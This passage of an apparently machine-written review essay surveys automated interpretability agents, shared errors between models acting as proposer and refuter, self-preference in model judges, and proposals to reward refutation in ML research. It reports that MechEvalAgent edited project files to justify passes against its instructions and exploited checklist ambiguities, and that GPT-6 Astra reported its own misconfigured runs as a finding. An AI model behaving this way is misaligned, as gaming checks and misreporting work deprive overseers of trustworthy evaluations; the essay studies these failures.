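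Three of the researchers applied the same checklist by hand, with one researcher per project, and agreed with MechEvalAgent on 81 to 89 per cent of items, depending on the category. However, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about 85 per cent of the time, because they recorded only 87 faults in roughly 600 judgements. The faults MechEvalAgent found are more informative than the agreement rate. It caught 67 of the 87 and reported 51 that the humans had missed. In one of the 20 it missed, a neuron's reported effect came from a single translation task, although the report implied that it was the average over all tasks. Humans took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent took under 30 minutes for most of the agents' projects and about an hour for the human-written ones.

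In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and the team had to restrict its access to files. Bai and colleagues also noticed that the agent tended to avoid negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass doubtful work, which a refuter should instead challenge.

The check on new models and data is lenient too, because the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset and needs only one successful example. Rerunning code also can't show that an inference was weak from the start. For example, one of the human-written projects was the work by Meng's team on where a network stores facts, and Hase's team needed a new experiment to find the problem with it.

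### Matching published explanations

Another way to evaluate an agent is to see whether it reaches the same explanations as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six circuits from earlier papers. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in each circuit and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could see where a head attends, patch activations, and write its own test sentences. It used about 14 tool calls per component. A second model, GPT-5, then matched each of its explanations to a published one.

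The agent looked competitive with the experts, but so did Claude when it was given some standard experimental results in a single request and allowed no follow-up experiments. Matching is also easy when there are few options. The circuit for greater numbers has only two published groups of components, so random guessing would be right half the time.

Some of the published explanations were doubtful. An earlier paper labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay's team checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that described this head correctly could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

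The agent may also have known some answers already. When the team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number and said what each group does. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. None of this was obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never said it recognised the indirect-object task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms.

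Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy on the indirect-object task hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, and then it fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's success. Accuracy may have held steady below that point because the agent partly remembered the answer, or because enough of the real pattern was still visible.

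### Swapping components

Haklay's team proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change what the network predicts. The team made two exchanges for each pair of heads, one of the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ) and one of the weights that decide what it copies (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

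$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(D_{KQ} + D_{OV}\right)$$

where each $D$ measures how far the exchange moved the network's predictions. The agent's groups of heads then receive a silhouette score. For each head, this compares $a$, its average distance to the others in its group, with $b$, its average distance to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Suppose heads A and B move names, while C and D detect repeated names. A is at distance 0.1 from B, 0.4 from C and 0.5 from D. If the agent groups A with B, then $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.45$ and A scores 0.78. If it wrongly groups A with C, then $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.3$ and A scores −0.25.

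On five of the six tasks, the experts' published groups averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The measure separates the experts' groups from random ones, but a perfect score is 1, so even the experts' groups are not well separated from each other. Two heads could also do the same job while reading from different directions in the residual stream, and swapping their weights would then still do damage. The score covers only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and describe them all wrongly. It also doesn't show whether an agent remembered the groups from a paper.

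### Agents that test their own explanations

Testing agents on obscure planted circuits avoids the problem that they may remember the answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of the InterpBench networks and leaves out the indirect-object ones because an agent might know them. Its system, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and designs an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the intervention refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop for single features, in which the agent compares several rival explanations.

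With Gemini 3.1 Pro, HyVE described the overall task correctly for 83 per cent of circuits, but for only 69 per cent when the team removed the testing stage. With two of the other three models, the gain from testing was three points or less. When the team gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code with no set procedure, it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in 12, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified as many tasks correctly as HyVE did, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent tested anything.

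Designing a good test and running it turned out to be separate skills. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned weaker tests, but 93 per cent of its attempts worked. Khan and colleagues did not try having one model plan and another run the code. They also tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a normally trained model. Gemini, which had given the best descriptions of the planted circuits, got seven of the ten components wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Claude got eight right and two partly right.

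### When proposer and refuter are the same model

Many of these systems assign proposing and refuting to different agents that run on the same model. In Mechanist's case studies, all four specialised agents used Claude Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.4 provided an outside review. MechEvalAgent's replications came from the same model in a fresh session. This separation keeps the proposer's notes and conversation from the refuter, but the refuter is still prone to the same mistakes.

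*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how similar those mistakes are on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Two answers from the same small model had errors that correlated at 0.91, and answers from two different models at 0.59. When $n$ estimates have errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them is only as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

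independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent answers. Thirty different models would do better, but would still be worth only about 1.7. Larger models share errors too. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Looking for faults differs from averaging estimates, because one agent that notices a fault is enough. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Reviews by Claude in a fresh session were hardly better than reviews in the original conversation. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while a Claude review paired with one by another company's model found 56.7 per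 cent. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A second Claude session still helped, because only 52 per cent of the errors found by either of two Claude sessions were found by both. That overlap was not much more than the 37 to 46 per cent between Claude and an outside model.

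Agreement between agents is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied pairs drawn from 15 open models judging whether claims were true. Some shared errors show up as contradictions, as when both models accept two claims that can't both be true. Others produce no contradiction, because both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not reduce this blind spot.

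A copy of the proposer can refute an explanation by finding a counterexample that others can rerun. If the copy finds none, the explanation gains much less support than it would from an independent refuter's failed search, because the copy may have overlooked the same thing as the proposer.

### Agents as judges of their own work

An agent that acts as judge may also favour its own side. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked eight answers to medical questions, including one of their own. Every judge favoured its own answer, placing it 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured themselves, nine marked themselves down and three did neither.

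Part of the apparent bias may be incompetence, since a judge that can't tell which answer is right may choose its own for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing each judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for those of similarly capable models. With this comparison, the average self-preference almost disappeared on a set of maths problems, but seven of 11 models still favoured their own answers significantly on a general-knowledge test.

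Agents can also misjudge their own experiments when there is no rival answer to compare them with. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of the research group Epoch AI. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

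### Setting agents against each other

A critic can help by giving the judge something definite to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a visual puzzle for which a proposer submitted a grid with 165 wrong cells. When only the proposer argued, the judge accepted the grid after checking just the cells that the proposer had declared correct. When a critic also took part, it named a condition that any right answer had to meet. The judge checked the grid against that condition cell by cell and rejected the answer. This is one selected case from a puzzle with a known solution, but a critic of a circuit explanation could similarly name an input for which the explanation makes a clear prediction.

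Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to focus on breaking claims, because an agent that can easily produce an analysis can attack one just as easily. Their own demonstration also shows how such attacks can mislead. They gave two agents the same health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods. For each extra 10 units of vitamin D, the first agent estimated a drop of 0.045 points on a depression scale (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant effect, with a 95 per cent range from a drop of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06. The first agent's estimate lies inside that range, so the second analysis doesn't contradict it, but a judge who looked only at whether each result was significant would have recorded a refutation.

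Mechanist's loop has the opposite weakness. When a result fails verification, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the result passes or the budget runs out. A false hypothesis therefore gets several chances to pass, unless the final test uses inputs that none of the agents has seen. The same problem would arise with a human proposer who kept changing the set-up.

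None of these experiments measures how much separating proposers from refuters helps in interpretability. To find out, researchers could give the explanations of Khan's 84 planted circuits to three kinds of refuter, each with the same budget: the agent that proposed them, a fresh copy of that agent, and a different model of similar ability. Some of the explanations would have to be correct, so that the scoring could also penalize refuters for rejecting true ones.

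## How research could reward refutation

A researcher would probably gain less from running that comparison than from spending the same time on a new method. A new method can become a conference paper, while a failed attempt to reproduce one often becomes a forum comment or is never written up.

### What refuters gain now

A member of Miller's team, which retested the indirect-object circuit, said in an online discussion that reimplementing other people's experiments takes a lot of time and often brings little reward. The team member had done so mainly because a software library they were building needed the same code. Another participant had repeated a well-known safety experiment on the effects of training a model on insecure code. The result still held with different training data, but the participant mentioned this only in a Twitter comment.

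*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from across machine learning. One researcher found that a new training algorithm had looked good partly because the team behind it had tuned the standard algorithm badly. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this, and described the finding only on Twitter. In another case, a critique appeared in a peer-reviewed journal but has only 2 per cent as many citations as the paper it criticised.

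Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques is scarce. Some of them were also the critics in several of the disputes they use as examples. The cases show that refutations can go unrewarded, but not how often this happens.

Critics may also keep a suspected failure to themselves. On an AI safety forum, a university student wrote that a popular paper was "mostly false" and owed its good statistics to a very specific evaluation set-up, but did not name the paper. One reader asked for the name, and another complained that without examples the post was "indistinguishable from noise". The student replied that naming the paper without a detailed explanation would be in bad taste, and that writing one would take about ten hours, which the student did not have.

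The complaint was fair, since nobody can check an accusation against an unnamed paper. The student's caution was reasonable too, but it let other researchers keep relying on a paper that at least one person thought was wrong.

Five proposals would reward refuters in different ways. They differ most in what a refuter receives after finding that a claim holds up.

| Proposal | What the refuter receives | If the claim holds up |
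|---|---|---|
| Conference track for refutations | A prestigious publication | Probably nothing, since the track favours work that changes people's beliefs |
| Replication team | A job or fellowship | The same |
| Continuous review platform | A visible record of small results | The same, if readers value confirmations |
| Payment per error | A fee and a bonus | The fee only |
| Registered report | A publication agreed in advance | The same |

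### A conference track for refutations

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fewer ways to correct a paper than journals do. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the largest conferences can't make anyone withdraw an accepted paper and have no process for attaching a correction to it. They want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading conferences, to create a separate track for critiques and to link each accepted critique to the paper it addresses.

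Reviewers would apply four criteria:

- **Rigour.** The evidence has to be strong enough for reviewers to assess it independently.
- **Substance.** The critique has to concern a central claim, method or assumption, and not a minor detail.
- **Constructiveness.** It should help to correct the record, and should discuss the research rather than the people who did it.
- **Significance.** Reviewers would consider how influential the original work is and how much the critique changes what the field believes.

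The original researchers would have a chance to respond and could take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the idea to NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created because researchers had too little incentive to publish such work and the usual criteria did not suit it.

As an example submission, they critiqued a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025. Using the paper's own evidence and further experiments with its code, they concluded that the evidence did not support the paper's central claim. A pilot of the track could show whether reviewers would reliably tell good critiques from bad ones, which this example can't.

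One objection is that conferences already accept important critiques. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and cite one that won an award. They reply that critiques have a harder time in review because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized, and a few have ties to it. The objection has some support in interpretability, where Hase's, Makelov's and Miller's teams all wrote full papers about other people's claims. But each team also contributed something new, such as Makelov's account of dormant pathways, and a retest alone might have been harder to publish.

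The track could also attract trivial or hostile submissions. The criteria are meant to keep these out, but they won't always be easy to apply. Reviewers are supposed to reject a critique that only corrects who deserves credit for an idea, yet one of the proposal's own examples is a complaint that the main result of an award-winning paper was already eight years old.

Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics who reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

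Under the significance criterion, a submission that overturns a famous result is strong, but one that tests the result equally carefully and finds that it holds is weak. Although Schaeffer and colleagues welcome reproducibility studies, a track that rewards changed beliefs would encourage refuters to keep trying set-ups until they found one where the result failed. If the track published mostly successful attacks, readers would also underestimate how often claims survive.

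The track can't help when a claim is too vague to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who complained that a paper called its method private without ever defining privacy, so nobody could prove it wrong. A paper that says only that some heads "implement" a behaviour has the same problem, because a refuter can't know whether it means that those heads are enough to produce the behaviour or that nothing else contributes to it.

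### Teams paid to replicate

The student who had not named the paper later founded Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety research. In the original discussion, the student estimated that $200,000 a year would pay a small team of early-career researchers to check most of the important safety papers. One reader said they would probably contribute at least $50,000, and another said they would probably contribute at least $100,000 but stressed that this was not a promise. The student planned to raise about $50,000 for a pilot.

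*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the group's founding statement, compares looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses. Investigators whose job is to find haunted houses will come back with convincing stories even though ghosts don't exist. The founder expected most replications to find no more than two very minor issues, and influential papers to be incomplete more often than plainly false.

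The group reimplements each experiment from the paper's description instead of rerunning the original code. It then looks for weaknesses, such as a badly implemented baseline or an effect that appears in only one family of models. If the replication fails, the group contacts the original researchers. If they still disagree, it publishes their comment alongside its report.

One researcher who supported the replication project worried that a replicator might call a paper false when its results are basically right but depend on details it leaves out. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* accepts that a replication is "just as dubious as the paper itself". If the group can't find out why an experiment failed, it plans to report what it tried and say the implications are unclear.

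The group chooses papers by how much they influence the way people talk about AI safety, how much other research depends on them, how likely they seem to fail, how hard they would be to replicate, and how recent they are. These criteria are a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the failure rate the group finds would be a poor estimate of the field's, because the group is more likely to select papers that look doubtful.

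In psychology, Transparent Replications avoids this bias by choosing recent papers from top journals at random. However, its first dozen replications allow only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If three of 12 papers failed, the true rate could be from about 5 to 57 per cent.

Some readers doubted that the group was needed. One asked for an example of a recent safety paper that had gone unquestioned for too long, where an early replication would have saved others time. The founder cited an older Redwood Research study, parts of which the team later said had been written up misleadingly. Another reader argued that important results attract scrutiny anyway, and a third said that AI companies probably test useful techniques internally. The founder replied that scrutiny often comes after others have built on a result, and that outsiders can't learn from tests that companies don't publish.

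The group's first fellowship took place in the summer of 2026. It was one of two programmes that the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory ran that summer, according to *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab*. In one replication, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) retested a finding about when models hide the influence of a hint in their written reasoning. The original study covered only Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot found the same pattern in 11 models from six families.

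That study concerned what models write, so it isn't evidence about circuits or features inside them. But it shows that a replication team can reward confirmation. Dhoot, whose replication confirmed the original claim and made it more general, received the same support as a fellow whose replication failed.

### A platform for unfinished results

A team of this kind can check only a few papers, and much of what people know about the rest never gets written up as a paper. Lan and colleagues want a shared online platform for failed replications, small counterexamples, partial results and experiments that extend someone else's. Anyone could comment on an entry or continue the work at any time, so review would not end when a conference accepted the paper.

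Someone who found that the indirect-object circuit gives the wrong name in sentences about necklaces could post those sentences. A second person could test sentences about rings, and a third could look for the parts of the network that cause the error. None of these contributions would be enough for a paper, but anyone who later wanted to build on the circuit could see them.

Lan and colleagues would also have the platform track what each claim depends on, including other claims. If a refuter showed that a widely used patching method was misleading, readers could find every circuit claim that relied on it. Over time, the platform's users would turn the advice that worked best into guidelines, which auditors could apply elsewhere. Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other sciences, such as the minimum details that biologists must report when they measure gene activity.

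Lan and colleagues expect this to work because interpretability already has active forums and chat servers, and many experiments cost little. But information posted on those forums gets scattered or lost because nobody has much reason to organise it, and the platform might fail for the same reason. They acknowledge that it would be less useful without active participation, and call on the field to encourage it. A better-organised site would make small refutations easier to find, but someone applying for a job would still benefit more from a paper unless employers began to count contributions to the platform.

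### Paying for each error

Software companies often pay outsiders who report security flaws. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, applies the idea to published research. Its organisers say that scientists discover most errors by chance and rarely have an incentive to look for them (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, *ERЯOR*, a summary of a talk about the project).

Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that the project has 250,000 Swiss francs for four years. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs for each paper they check, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, depending on how serious the errors are. According to an extract from Elson's own account on Slashdot, the scientists whose work they check receive 250 francs for their help and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. A paper with no errors could therefore cost 1,500 francs, so the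 budget would cover at most about 166 such papers, before administrative costs.

Whether such payments make checking worthwhile depends on how likely the paper is to be wrong. Let $c$ be the cost of the checker's time, $f$ the fixed fee and $B$ the bonus for a serious error. Let $p$ be the chance that the paper contains such an error, and $d$ the chance that the checker finds it if it's there. The checker at least breaks even, on average, when

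$$f + p\,d\,B \ge c$$

Suppose checking a circuit claim takes 20 hours at 50 francs an hour, so $c$ is 1,000 francs, and the checker finds 60 per cent of serious errors. The table shows what happens without a fixed fee.

| Chance that the claim is seriously wrong | Average income from a 2,500-franc bonus | Bonus needed to cover 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 francs | 33,333 francs |
| 10% | 150 francs | 16,667 francs |
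| 50% | 750 francs | 3,333 francs |
| 80% | 1,200 francs | 2,083 francs |

A bonus of 2,500 francs covers the checker's time only if the claim has at least a two-thirds chance of being wrong. Refuters paid only by bonus would therefore check claims that already look weak and leave widely trusted ones alone. With a fixed fee of 1,000 francs, checking pays however likely the claim is to be wrong.

A reader of the student's forum post offered a similar mixture of $250 for an honest attempt to replicate the unnamed paper and another $250 if the paper failed to replicate, with a third party as judge. The offer was most attractive to someone who already believed the paper was false. The student was 98 per cent sure they would stand by the criticism after a proper check. If the judge agreed that often, the average payment would be $495, or about $50 an hour for ten hours' work. Someone who thought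 the paper had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong could expect only about $275, even if they were certain to find any error.

A bounty can also pay people for false alarms. When few claims are wrong, false alarms can outnumber real discoveries, as they can in audits for hidden behaviours. A judge therefore needs to confirm each error before anyone gets paid, and the judge's time adds to the cost.

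The calculation is different for the field than for the checker. If a serious error would waste 400 hours of other people's work, finding it saves 20,000 francs. With a 10 per cent chance of an error and a 60 per cent chance of finding it, the check saves 1,200 francs on average, which is more than it costs. If the error would waste only 100 hours of one student's work, the average saving is 300 francs and the check isn't worth paying for. This supports Second Look's policy of favouring papers that other research depends on. ERROR likewise favours highly cited papers.

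AI could make bounties practical by lowering the cost of checking claims. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found that the lowest cost of detecting half of the errors in a benchmark of policy-evaluation papers had fallen about 90-fold in a year. If a circuit check cost 100 francs instead of 1,000, a bonus of 1,667 francs would cover it even for a claim with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The judge would then have many more reports to confirm.

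*Bounty hunting for blunders*, in The Transmitter, explains that ERROR also needs the consent of the people whose work it checks. Dementia Researcher adds that only those people can supply the data and code. Scientists who suspect a mistake in their own paper have a reason to refuse, and 500 francs is unlikely to persuade them. A bounty on circuits in GPT-2 small would not need anyone's permission, because the model is public and a refuter can write new test sentences.

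### Accepting a paper before the results exist

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and the planned methods before the researchers collect their data. If the reviewers approve, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Refuters are then assured of a publication even if the claim survives, and proposers even if their explanation fails, so neither has to search for a set-up that gives a publishable answer.

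Psychologists use the format to retest well-known findings. *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, for example, is a registered replication of a 1973 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The published reviews go into small practical details. One reviewer wanted missing values marked in a way that standard software recognises, and a data file that opens without a specialised statistics program.

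The format would need changes to work for interpretability. A psychologist who has not yet recruited anyone can't know the result, but GPT-2 small and the usual test sentences are already public. A proposer could run the experiment in an afternoon, see that it works, and then submit it as a plan. Reviewers could prevent this by having a judge write new test sentences after the plan is approved, or by requiring a test on a model that its developer has not yet released.

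Most circuit research also begins with exploration, which nobody can plan in detail. Wang's team could not have registered the 26 heads before finding them. A registered report would suit the next step, when the proposer or a refuter tests a finished explanation. If a journal had approved the original plan for McCann's work on the bracket network, it could have objected to McCann's changes to the tests or labelled the new tests as unplanned.

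The main drawback is that reviewing the plan takes weeks or months, and by the end the field may have moved on to another model. This delay matters less for a claim that many researchers have used for years, such as the one about the indirect-object circuit, than for one about a newly released model.

### Closed models and commercial employers

None of these incentives can help a refuter who lacks access to the network. Claude's weights are not public, so Ronge and colleagues had to test Anthropic's feature claims on Llama, and Anthropic could reasonably reply that its own features might be better.

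The same difficulty arose over introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a failed attempt to reproduce, in a large open model, an effect that an earlier study had reported in Claude. The paper concludes that introspection is not a general property of large chatbots, but suggests that something in Anthropic's training might produce it in Claude. Another group, using a more sensitive measure, did find signs of introspection in smaller open models. The null result therefore limits how general the claim can be, but does not refute the original finding about Claude.

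Companies can let outsiders review their evidence without releasing a model. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's evidence that a training mistake had not made its models' written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI after talking with its staff, and invited other AI companies to ask for similar reviews. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but the company still chooses which experiments to run and what to share.

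A more demanding arrangement would let a refuter send code to the company, which would run it on the closed model and publish the output. To test a feature's label, the refuter could submit a thousand passages that fit the label and a thousand that don't, and the company would return only the feature's activation on each. That would reveal very little about the weights. Before seeing the passages, the company would have to agree to publish the results, or it could withhold any it disliked.

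Employers can also discourage refutation by their own employees. An employee of a company that sells interpretability tools may know more about the weaknesses of its methods than any outsider, but their income depends on the company's success. Goodfire drew criticism on social media for its employees' non-disparagement agreements, and Anthropic had faced a similar controversy earlier. Whether such an agreement prevents an employee from publishing a failed replication depends on its wording, and employees who are unsure may stay silent even if it doesn't.

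Junior researchers face a different risk, because the person whose work they criticise might later review their papers or decide whether to hire them. Schaeffer and colleagues add that when students can't reproduce a famous laboratory's result, other people may blame them. Second Look relies largely on junior researchers. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* expects that reasonable people won't hold honest criticism against anyone. One researcher who often contacts other teams about their code has found this to be true. Most replied within two weeks and were glad of the interest, and junior researchers sometimes spent hours going through files on a call. But that researcher was asking for help, which is easier to welcome than a public refutation.

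Critics can protect themselves by publishing anonymously, as inneratom-ai did in the dispute over neurons, but then they can't put the work on a CV, and readers can't tell whether they have a stake in the outcome. A journal or replication team could publish the critique under its own name and privately confirm to employers who did the work. It would also have to disclose any conflict of interest the critic had, since readers couldn't check for one themselves.
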